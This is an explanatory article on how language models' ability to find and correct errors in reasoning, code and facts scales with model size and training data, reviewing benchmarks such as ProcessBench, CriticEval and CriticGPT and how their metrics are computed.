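# How the Ability of Language Models to Find and Correct Errors Changes with Model Size and Training Data

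## What is measured when a model critiques or corrects?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, write software and summarise documents, and the models make mistakes at all three. One remedy is to ask a language model to look for errors in the finished answer. The model that wrote the answer is called the *generator* and the model that checks it is called the *critic*, though a single model can do both jobs.

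Researchers are interested in critics partly because they could help people supervise models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out that training a model on human feedback depends on people being able to judge its output, and that fully checking a program or a factual claim takes a lot of effort and expertise. A critic that pointed to the flaw would make judging easier. Whether critics improve as models grow has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as finding an error.

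### Size, data and scaling trends

A language model consists mostly of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers split the training text into *tokens*, words or fragments of words. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the *loss* measures how bad its predictions are.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count roughly two operations per parameter to run one token forward through the network (a multiplication and an addition), and about twice as many for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about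 8.4 × 10²² operations. The formula fits a standard "dense" model, which uses every parameter on every token. Compute can rise because the model is larger, because it was trained on more data, or both, and readers can't tell which from a chart that shows only compute.

A *scaling trend* is a regular relation between one of these quantities and performance. Kaplan's team found that loss follows a power law, so with enough data, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Their exponent for compute implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, if the model size suits the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that such a law is a local empirical fit, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, the law also does not establish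 how fast a model's ability to find errors should improve, or whether the improvement should be smooth.

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further. In *fine-tuning*, they train it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want; Saunders and colleagues used critiques written by people. In *reinforcement learning*, the model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from an automatic check of the final answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used scores from such a model to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

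These later stages complicate any comparison by size, since two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained quite differently. The horizontal axis of a scaling chart also varies between studies. Saunders and colleagues ranked their five pre-trained models by loss after fine-tuning because the models were not directly comparable. McAleese and colleagues recorded each model's pre-training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

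### Four tasks and one wrong answer

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, print a problem about discounted razors. Razors come four to a pack, at $4 a pack, with a second pack free for each one bought, and the customer also has a $2 coupon. What does each razor cost if she takes two packs? PaLM-2-L, a Google model of the time, reasoned roughly as follows:

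1. Two packs of four make 8 razors.
2. Two packs at $4 each, minus the $2 coupon, cost $6.
3. $6 divided by 8 is $0.75, so each razor costs 75 cents.

The second pack was free, so she pays $2 in all, and a razor costs 25 cents.

*Error detection* means saying whether the answer contains an error, and here the right output is "incorrect". *Error localisation* means saying where the error is, here "step 2". Step 3 is harder to classify because its division is correct and only its input is wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard the status of such later steps as debatable, so their widely used test of localisation, *ProcessBench*, requires the critic to give only the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong, here that the solution charges for two packs although the offer makes one of them free. *Correction* means producing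 a revised answer, here 25 cents.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. A critic may say "incorrect" by luck, and a model may reach 25 cents by solving the problem again from scratch, without identifying the error in step 2. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three models on their own wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it repaired 29% of them when Li asked it to verify and correct its work. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 82% as wrong and repaired 27%. This is a small single-author preprint on old models, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but gaps this wide are hard to attribute to chance.

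Many papers also use the term *verification* for scoring or labelling an answer as right or wrong, with or without a written critique. These scores can be used to pick the best of several answers, and the resulting rise in average quality is called the *generation-verification gap*.

The razor case is one of self-critique, since PaLM-2-L also wrote the critique that caught the mistake. When critics check a fixed set of answers, they all face the same errors, so a higher score means a better critic. When each model checks its own answers, the errors change with the model. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and those that remain are presumably in the areas where it is weakest. Luo and colleagues, following Saunders and colleagues, add that a model able to detect a flaw would logically not have produced it. Having fewer errors to check also makes the detection rate less precise. The strongest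 model in Li's test made only 30 errors in 500 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for its 57% detection rate runs from 37% to 75%. A model family can therefore improve steadily on a fixed set and show no clear trend on its own answers.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, 40 flawed and 60 sound, and flags 30 of the flawed ones and 12 of the sound ones.

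In this example, a critic judges 40 flawed solutions and 60 sound ones, and flags 30 of the flawed and 12 of the sound. *Recall* is the share of flawed solutions that it flags (30 of 40, or 75%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound solutions that it flags (12 of 60, or 20%). *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right (30 of 42, or 71%). *Accuracy* is the share of all its verdicts that are right (30 flawed solutions flagged and 48 sound ones passed, or 78 of 100, which is 78%).

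These numbers mean little without the *chance level*, the score that a critic with no skill would get. Three such critics, on the same 100 solutions, do as follows:

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic above | 75% | 20% | 71% | 78% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | undefined | 60% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

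An accuracy of 60% is thus no evidence of skill here, and neither is a recall of 100% by itself. Li's detection figures are recall on wrong answers only, with no false-alarm rate, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% could mean that it can tell wrong answers from right ones or that it labels most answers wrong regardless.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same critic, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, reviews 1,000 solutions of which only 100 are flawed, it flags 75 flawed solutions and 180 sound ones, and its precision drops to 29%. Precision falls here only because the generator makes fewer errors.

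A critic's score also depends on how solutions are labelled as correct or flawed. Luo and colleagues labelled mathematics answers by the final number alone. Zheng and colleagues had experts read every step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set. Flagging one of these flawed solutions counts as a correct detection under step-by-step labels but as a false alarm under final-answer labels.

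### The F1 score in reasoning benchmarks

ProcessBench combines two accuracies so that a critic can't score well by approving or condemning everything. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the first wrong step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which is closer to the lower of the two. A critic with 40% on flawed solutions and 95% on sound ones gets 2 × 40 × 95 / 135, or about 56%, compared with an ordinary average of 67.5%. A critic that approves everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 50%.

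Both failures occur in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, accepted every correct solution to grade-school problems but located only 7.7% of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B located 32.0% of the errors but accepted only 0.8% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 1.6. Llama-3.1-8B would rank higher if the two were compared only on recall, the share of errors located.

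The name "F1" can be confusing because papers use it for different measures. In most of machine learning it means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 73% for the worked case above. ProcessBench uses it for the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, which is 77% for the same case. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on olympiad proofs, calls the ProcessBench version "Balanced F1". *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses the same name and applies the measure to verdicts on whole proofs. Both papers treat a correct proof as the "positive" case, so their "true negative rate" is what this section has called recall. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports a different measure, "Step F1", which scores whether each step of a text-based argument is correctly labelled faithful or unfaithful. The original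 ProcessBench score remains in use, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Even under the same formula, scores depend on the task and the number of attempts. Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, on the same 200 solutions in three ways. It scored 89.5 when only the verdict on the whole solution counted, 85.8 when every step counted, and 69.7 when it had to identify the first error. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 88.0 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 70.9 on a single attempt. Their main results use the vote for open models but one attempt for GPT-4o and o1-mini, so the two groups' scores are not strictly comparable.

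### Grading a written critique

A written critique has no single correct wording, and researchers have graded it in several ways. McAleese and colleagues showed human raters four critiques of the same program side by side, without revealing their source. The raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. They agreed much more often about the known bug than about the other qualities. The researchers also found that a critique with more claims is more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to contain a false claim, a trade-off they compare to the one between recall and precision.

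A known reference error also makes automatic grading more trustworthy. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score critiques from 1 to 10 against a reference critique that people had checked and revised, with the reference's score fixed at 8. GPT-4's scores agreed closely with human judgement, but considerably less so without the reference. A few artificial tasks need no judge. For example, Saunders and colleagues had models critique sums of two six-digit numbers. The critique had to name a wrong digit and its correct value, which a short program could check.

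Another approach is to judge a critique by the revision it leads to. Lan and colleagues found that critiques with higher marks led to better revisions, and for mathematics and code they scored corrections by the share that matched the known answer or passed the tests. However, a capable reviser may solve the problem again without using the critique. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared revisions made with and without a critique, and only the difference can be attributed to the critique. In *self-correction*, the generator revises its own answer without outside information. A fair score must count the right answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it fixes.

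### Planted and natural errors

The 75-cent answer is a *natural error* because the model itself overlooked the offer. Changing "8 razors" to "6 razors" in a correct solution would create a *planted error*. Planting errors is useful because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and where. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries.

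Planted errors may not resemble the errors that models make. Pandit and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks in which a language model inserts mistakes into correct solutions. Results from CriticGPT partly support it. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, and relative to ChatGPT, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that this version had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

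People have to find natural errors, which takes a lot of work and affects which errors end up in the test set. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions. Zheng and colleagues assigned three to five experts to each solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions overall, mostly because the experts did not agree. They acknowledge that the discarded solutions may have included particularly hard cases. In the CriticGPT study, a person had already caught each of the natural bugs once, and these bugs were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones. Pham and colleagues deliberately made their test set difficult by building it from arguments on which three language-model judges had disagreed.

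## Do larger models find more errors?

Researchers isolate the effect of size by giving the same set of answers to critics of several sizes. Saunders and colleagues and the CriticGPT team trained their critics for the task, but most of the experiments below prompt general-purpose models. The most detailed of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced all the models involved. The scores are therefore out of date, but they show the trend better than newer studies, which report fewer results by size.

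### The first benchmark and its threshold

Luo and colleagues built their test from three public question sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), HumanEval (164 hand-written Python problems) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions). PaLM-2 models answered each mathematics and TruthfulQA question 64 times and each programming problem 100 times, which gave about 780,000 answers. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the known result or, for code, by running tests on it.

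The researchers then discarded nearly all of this data. They wanted wrong answers that looked right, so for mathematics and TruthfulQA they used the most common wrong answer to each question, and for code they used the programs that passed the most tests while failing at least one. They also preferred questions on which the generator gave the right answer and its most common wrong answer about equally often. This left 3,234 answers, exactly half of them wrong, so a critic that guesses scores 50%.

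Each critic saw a few worked examples, wrote an analysis and ended with the verdict "correct" or "incorrect". It was scored on its accuracy over eight runs. The critics were models from Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families, without fine-tuning, and ChatGPT was added for reference. Every critic of medium size or smaller scored close to 50% on all three parts. PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM-2, did clearly better on mathematics and TruthfulQA but reached only 54.14% on code. The 1,082 code answers come from at most 164 problems, so the small margin above 50% may be partly luck. Luo's team found the weak code result unsurprising because expert engineers also have trouble judging a program without running it.

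They concluded that critique is probably an *emergent* ability. The term comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If critique is emergent, researchers can't use tests on small critics to predict when a useful one will arrive.

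### Could the threshold be an artefact?

The evidence for a sudden jump is weak. Only one pre-trained critic did clearly better than chance, and Google did not publish its number of parameters. One such result is as consistent with a gradual rise as with a jump.

An apparent threshold can also come from the metric researchers use. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that, for a given task and model family, apparent emergence often results from the choice of metric, typically one that gives no partial credit. This could affect measurements of critique. Suppose a critic must get eight steps of checking right to reach an informed verdict, and otherwise guesses. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5*p*⁸. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts accuracy from 53% to 58%, and raising it from 0.8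 to 0.9 lifts it to 72%. The skill at each step improves evenly, yet on a chart the smaller critics would seem to be doing little more than guessing, and the largest would seem to have gained a new ability.

Some thresholds remain even under a finer measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right option, rather than by whether they answered correctly. Performance still began to climb only after the pre-training loss had dropped below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues on learning facts from synthetic biographies, in which even the loss showed sharp transitions with model size. These experiments tested knowledge, though, and Luo's critic models might behave differently.

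*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) is a closer comparison, since it covers error detection with a graded score. It used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to rate the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It then measured how likely a wrong answer was to get a higher error score than a right one. Larger verifiers did better within each model series, but even those with 3 billion parameters clearly improved on the standard probe. Small models thus seem to carry usable information about errors, whether or not they can express it in writing.

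Failure to follow the format could hide such information. When a critic's output contained no verdict, Luo and colleagues counted it as "correct". Because half the answers were correct, a critic that never gave a verdict would score exactly 50%, the same as guessing. If a share *f* of outputs lacks a verdict, and the omissions are unrelated to whether the answer is right, a critic with true accuracy *A* scores (1 − *f*)*A* + 0.5*f*. A critic with 70% accuracy that omitted half its verdicts would therefore score 60%. Luo's team describe such omissions as rare, and the worked examples in the prompt should have helped prevent them, so they probably had little effect on the results. They matter more in a later benchmark, discussed below.

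The choice of items probably matters most. Luo's team removed easy questions and obvious mistakes, and for code they kept all the hard problems because HumanEval is small. When they didn't filter questions by certainty, critics were more accurate on questions the generator was more certain about. They also found that larger PaLM-2 models were generally good at judging answers from smaller ones, whose errors tend to be more obvious. Easier items would presumably have lifted some medium-sized critics above chance, so the size at which critique "emerges" on this benchmark depends partly on which items were chosen.

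### Four skills in the same families

CriticEval, the benchmark by Lan and colleagues, covers nine kinds of task, including translation, summarising, mathematics and code. It separately scores correction, *feedback* (writing a critique of an answer and rating the answer), *comparison* (picking the better of two answers) and *meta-feedback* (rating somebody else's critique).

The table gives results for two model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama-2. The correlations compare the critic's ratings with human ratings, where 100 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means no agreement.

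| Critic | Written feedback (1–10) | Feedback ratings (correlation) | Corrections that pass | Comparisons right | Meta-feedback (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 4.05 | −8 | 32% | 5% | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 4.81 | 14 | 38% | 16% | 11 |
| Qwen-72B | 5.57 | 43 | 55% | 44% | 28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.44 | 21 | 21% | 5% | 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.70 | 31 | 25% | 23% | 31 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.12 | 33 | 42% | 21% | 28 |

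Written feedback improves with each increase in model size, by nearly equal amounts in the Qwen family, with no sign of a threshold. For the same Qwen models' ratings, however, the correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero at 7B and 14B and moderate at 72B. The skill might seem emergent from the ratings alone, even though the same models' written critiques improve steadily.

The comparison scores start well below chance, which is 25% here because Lan's team showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the critic preferred the right answer both times. A critic that always chose the first answer would score zero, so the 5% scores suggest a strong preference for one position. Part of the larger Qwen models' gain from 5% to 44% came from a weaker position preference, and the rest came from better judgement.

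How much correction improves with model size depends on the task. In mathematics and code, the pass rates in the table keep rising up to the largest models. On five language tasks, where GPT-4 graded the corrections from 1 to 10, Llama-2's score rose from 6.02 at 7B to 7.11 at 13B but was still 7.11 at 70B. Either the corrections stopped improving after 13B, or they improved in ways that GPT-4's grades didn't reflect.

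Meta-feedback, the task of judging a critique, shows the weakest relation to model size. Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2 scored 3 at 7B and 4 at 20B, and the larger of two Mistral models scored lower than the smaller (27 against 32). The task may have been too hard for all of these models. GPT-4-turbo, by far the strongest critic in the study, scored 63.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, introduced above for its F1 score, is a stricter test because the critic must identify the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues had twelve Qwen and Llama models write its 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, then tested several model families at more than one size. Every critic judged the same solutions, though most of the critics below had also written some of them. The table shows averages across the four difficulty levels, weighted equally.

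| Family | Parameters (billions) | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 | 31% → 18% | 7% → 93% | 11.1 → 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 38% → 41% | 3% → 74% | 5.1 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2 | 7 → 72 | 28% → 40% | 10% → 66% | 13.6 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 → 72 | 31% → 46% | 35% → 93% | 32.6 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 → 72 | 11% → 31% | 94% → 96% | 19.9 → 45.5 |
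| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 → 32 | 4% → 41% | 99% → 91% | 6.7 → 56.1 |

F1 rises steeply with model size in every family, but for different reasons. The small general-purpose models in the first three rows marked nearly every solution as wrong. The larger models in those families improved mostly by accepting more of the correct solutions. The share of errors they located rose modestly or, for Llama 3, fell by almost half. The small mathematics and programming models accepted nearly every solution, and the larger models in those two families located many more errors.

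So the claim that larger models find more errors is only loosely true of the general-purpose families from 2024, though their larger models did raise far fewer false alarms. The table probably also understates how much these families improved with size at locating errors. Flawed grade-school solutions had about five steps on average, and many errors came early, so a critic that always names some early step will sometimes be right by chance. The small models must have located some errors this way.

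These figures are also relevant to the dispute about emergence. On the hardest problems, the F1 of Llama 3.1 rose from 1.6 at 8B to 41.0 at 70B, entirely because the larger model accepted more of the sound solutions. It located slightly fewer errors than the smaller one (30.7% against 32.0%), so the jump in F1 does not show that an ability to find errors appeared suddenly.

The format problem also appears here. In a single attempt, always taking the most probable next token, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located none of the 207 errors in the grade-school set and accepted 20.2% of the sound solutions. Naming steps at random would have located some errors, and approving everything would have accepted all the sound solutions, so most of the model's outputs probably contained no usable answer. The single-attempt score therefore mainly measures whether the model could complete the exercise. With a vote over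 eight sampled attempts, it accepted every sound solution, presumably because at least one attempt usually gave a readable verdict.

### Standard and reasoning models

Model type made as large a difference as size on ProcessBench. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 71.5, while the standard Qwen2.5 models averaged 49.3 at the same size and 61.2 at 72B. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, and its standard model GPT-4o scored 61.9.

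Without the eight-attempt vote, the average is 49.1 for QwQ, 45.2 for the standard 32B model and 58.5 for the standard 72B model. QwQ's lead over the standard model of equal size shrinks from 22 points to 4, and the 72B model scores highest. Even without the vote, QwQ located more errors than the standard 32B model at every difficulty level, but it accepted far fewer correct solutions, only 31.9% on one of the two olympiad-level sets. Its verdicts were inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and voting reduced the effect of that inconsistency. OpenAI's o1-mini did well without a vote. Longer reasoning before the verdict could clearly produce a much better critic in 2024, though QwQ did so reliably only with repeated attempts.

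### Newer families

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that larger models find more errors. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labelled individual reasoning steps as true or false more accurately than a 1.7-billion-parameter one on mathematics, logic and common-sense questions. This held both with a specialised search method and with plain prompting by example.

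*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tested 21 fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models answered questions from nine datasets, which ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to social science, and then judged the answers. Each critic reasoned before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers discarded any output without a verdict. Small critics were therefore not marked wrong for breaking the format, but discarding those outputs may inflate their scores if the cases they fail to finish are the hard ones.

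Accuracy rose with size, and larger critics consistently rejected fewer correct answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted sometimes fell with size but often rose, for example when DeepSeek models judged answers from their own family. When the answers came from other families, critics that were better at solving the problems accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. As in ProcessBench's general-purpose families, size reduced false alarms more dependably than missed errors, although this study tested models a generation newer on a much wider range of questions.

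*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a verifier's problem-solving ability is related to how well it verifies, but that the relation is nonlinear and changes with the difficulty of the problem. A larger verifier may therefore do much better than a smaller one on one set of problems and only slightly better on another.

A newer model can also find errors better than an older, larger one from the same family. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models find errors in the actions of tool-using agents, performance rose with size in both the Qwen and Llama families. However, a revised 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found the first error more often than the original 8-billion-parameter one (44.4% against 40.7%).

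### The gain from a tenfold increase

The gain per tenfold increase in parameters is the difference between two models' scores divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their parameter counts. Qwen2.5's score on ProcessBench rises from 32.6 to 61.2 over slightly more than a tenfold increase, which works out to about 28 points per tenfold. The same calculation gives 19 points for Llama 3, 25 for Qwen2.5-Math, 36 for Qwen2 and 51 for Llama 3.1. It gives 75 for Qwen2.5-Coder, but the largest model in that family has less than five times the parameters of the smallest, so the figure extrapolates a steep gain beyond the range of sizes tested.

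These slopes depend heavily on the method. With one attempt instead of the vote, the slope for Llama 3.1 drops from 51 to about 32 and the slope for Qwen2.5 from 28 to about 21. The differences between families are similar in scale on CriticEval, where a tenfold increase in model size raised scores for written feedback by about 0.7 points out of ten in the Llama-2 family and 1.5 in the Qwen family.

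Differences other than size also affect how well models find errors. Meta released three 70-billion-parameter models in 2024, Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, and their ProcessBench averages were 29.1, 52.7 and 58.0. Better training at constant size added about as much as a tenfold increase in size did in most families. Some small models also score far above much larger ones from other developers. On CriticEval, for example, InternLM2-7B wrote better feedback than Llama-2-70B (5.20 against 4.12).

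Larger models generally do better. The largest model beat the smallest on overall score in all six ProcessBench families and all four CriticEval families, and Lu et al. found that accuracy rose with size in newer models. But scores don't always rise with each increase in size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32B model scored lower on ProcessBench than the 14B model (49.3 against 52.2) because it approved more solutions, including flawed ones. The gains were also uneven. Doubling the parameters from 7B to 14B added almost 20 points, but the 72B model scored 61, when the same gain per doubling would have brought it to about 98.

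## Does more training data make a better critic?

Meta's three 70-billion-parameter models of 2024 differ by almost 30 points on ProcessBench, so something other than parameter count must affect their scores. Training data is an obvious candidate. A developer can add more ordinary pre-training text, little of which teaches checking, or examples made to teach it, such as critiques or pairs of better and worse answers. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, while the largest set of checking examples discussed below has about 30 billion.

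### Recovery from planted errors during pre-training

Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested whether language models can correct errors after pre-training alone in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They used 40 published *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training, from the open OLMo-2 family. The models had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint had been trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion.

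The team gave each checkpoint a question, a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait,". They counted how often the model then reached the right answer. To plant errors in solutions to grade-school problems, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite a correct solution as a short computer program, put an error into the program and turn it back into prose. They used seven kinds of change, including a wrong starting quantity, an omitted step and a pointless extra step at the end. In the razor problem, a wrong starting quantity might be "8 × 2 = 16 razors", which makes each razor cost 12.5 cents instead of 25. After discarding changes that left the final answer intact, the team had 9,070 flawed solutions. They built five more test sets by related methods, covering code, logic, trivia and a cleaned-up version of the same grade-school problems.

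Recovery rose with training compute on all six sets. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfectly straight line, but this doesn't measure how steep the rise was. Models recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, which is easy to do when most of the sets contain thousands of questions.

The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to identify responses that explicitly acknowledged a mistake, so that they could distinguish real corrections from problems solved afresh. On the grade-school problems, correct answers with an acknowledgement became more common as compute grew (a correlation of 0.86), while correct answers without one did not (0.01). On trivia questions, which mostly test memory, correct answers without an acknowledgement also became more common (0.62).

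Varying the prompt helps to separate noticing an error from repairing it. The team tried the grade-school problems with no prompt after the flawed reasoning, and also with the full admission "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," fell between the two, and it closely matched a weighted average:

accuracy after "Wait," = *e* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *A*

Here *e* is how often the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,", *B* is its accuracy after the full admission, and *A* is its accuracy with no prompt, when it recovers silently. For example, if *e* is 40%, *B* is 70% and *A* is 20%, the result is 40%. More pre-training raised *e*, so the models acknowledged errors more often without being told about them. It also raised *A*, so some of the improvement came without the models openly acknowledging an error.

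The main weakness of this evidence is that every solution contained an error, so the acknowledgement rate measures how often models caught errors but not how often they would wrongly flag correct solutions. The team also ran a test that doesn't rely on acknowledgements, measuring the probability each model assigned to the right and wrong final answers after reading the flawed reasoning. The wrong answer remained more probable, but the difference shrank during pre-training and almost vanished at some checkpoints of the 32B model. Pre-training therefore seems to reduce the influence of faulty reasoning on what a model writes next.

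The trend was much weaker when models faced their own errors. For each model size, Shah and colleagues kept only the questions that every checkpoint had answered wrongly, and showed each checkpoint its own failed attempt. Models still acknowledged errors more often as compute increased, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. The correlations for reaching the right answer ranged from 0.09 on trivia to 0.69 on one of the code tests, and were about 0.3 on grade-school problems. The selection explains some of this, because a question that even the last checkpoint got wrong is probably too hard for the model. The sets were also small, with only 68 grade-school questions for the 32B model. Still, on these questions the models became much more likely to say they had made a mistake, but not much better at fixing it.

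### What happens when size and tokens grow together

The compute figures in these correlations come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. A 7B model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens therefore has the same compute figure as a 32B model trained on about 0.85 trillion, so the correlations can't show which of the two recovers from errors more often.

Comparing the last checkpoints of each size doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because the larger OLMo-2 models were also trained on more text: 3.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model, 5.0 trillion for the 13B and 6.1 trillion for the 32B. If the 32B model is the best at recovering from errors, the reason could be its size, the additional text, or an interaction in which the additional text helps only a model large enough to use it. Any comparison of finished models has this problem if their developers trained the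 larger ones on more data.

Model size and training data probably each help separately. Within the 7B series, the number of parameters is fixed while the number of training tokens rises about a hundredfold, and the team describe the ability as appearing early and improving steadily over training. They also tested finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, treating size as the only difference, and recovery rose with size. The number of extra tokens needed to make up for a smaller model remains unknown.

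Even comparing checkpoints from a single run doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the amount of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, towards the end of training. A checkpoint taken one trillion tokens into a longer run is therefore probably somewhat worse than the final model from a run planned to end at one trillion.

### When a model can verify a fact but not recall it

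Careful reading can reveal an arithmetic error, but it won't reveal a wrong date to a reader who never knew the right one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how much exposure a model needs to recall a fact and how much it needs to verify one. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how often a given fact appears in the training text, so they used 150 invented facts. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

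Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After every pass through the data, they tested recall by asking the models to name the cure, and verification by asking them to accept the true statement and reject a false one. The training data contained none of these questions.

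Verification improved before recall in all eight models. With very little exposure, the models could do neither. With more, they judged statements well above chance but still failed to name the answer. With enough exposure, both abilities levelled off and the difference mostly disappeared, although it persisted in the smaller Phi-4 model.

Verification has an advantage only in the middle range because a model needs less exposure to a fact to verify it than to recall it. Verifying requires only a choice between "true" and "false", while recalling requires the model to produce one particular name out of everything it could write. A weak association between the drug and the disease may be enough to tip a true-or-false judgement but not enough to produce the name. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not see when the model gained either ability.

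Larger models learned the facts in fewer passes, but their size may not be the only reason. According to the token counts that Davidson and colleagues list, the larger Gemma 3 model was pre-trained on three times as much text as the smaller one, and the larger Phi-4 model on twice as much. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 pairs, both models were pre-trained on the same amount.

Further training could also make the models worse. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' recall of the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The researchers then replaced the answer to a fact in all its training sentences. The models switched to naming the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both answers because they hadn't learned that the old one was now wrong. Such a critic would approve outdated claims,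 and real text often includes an update without any statement that the old version no longer holds.

### The same pattern in commercial models

To see whether this happens outside the laboratory, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 model families on three kinds of public record from 2002 to 2024. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 share index as facts with heavy coverage, NBA basketball scores as facts with moderate coverage, and winning lottery numbers as facts with little coverage. They made false statements by altering the true figures, for instance by changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

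The results followed the same order. Models could neither recall nor verify the facts of older events with little coverage. As events became more recent and better covered, models first became better at verifying than recalling, and then did both well. This change came earliest for share prices, and models never fully reached the last stage for lottery numbers. GPT-5.4's results for basketball games from around 2013 are in the middle stage. It recalled 50% of the scores but accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

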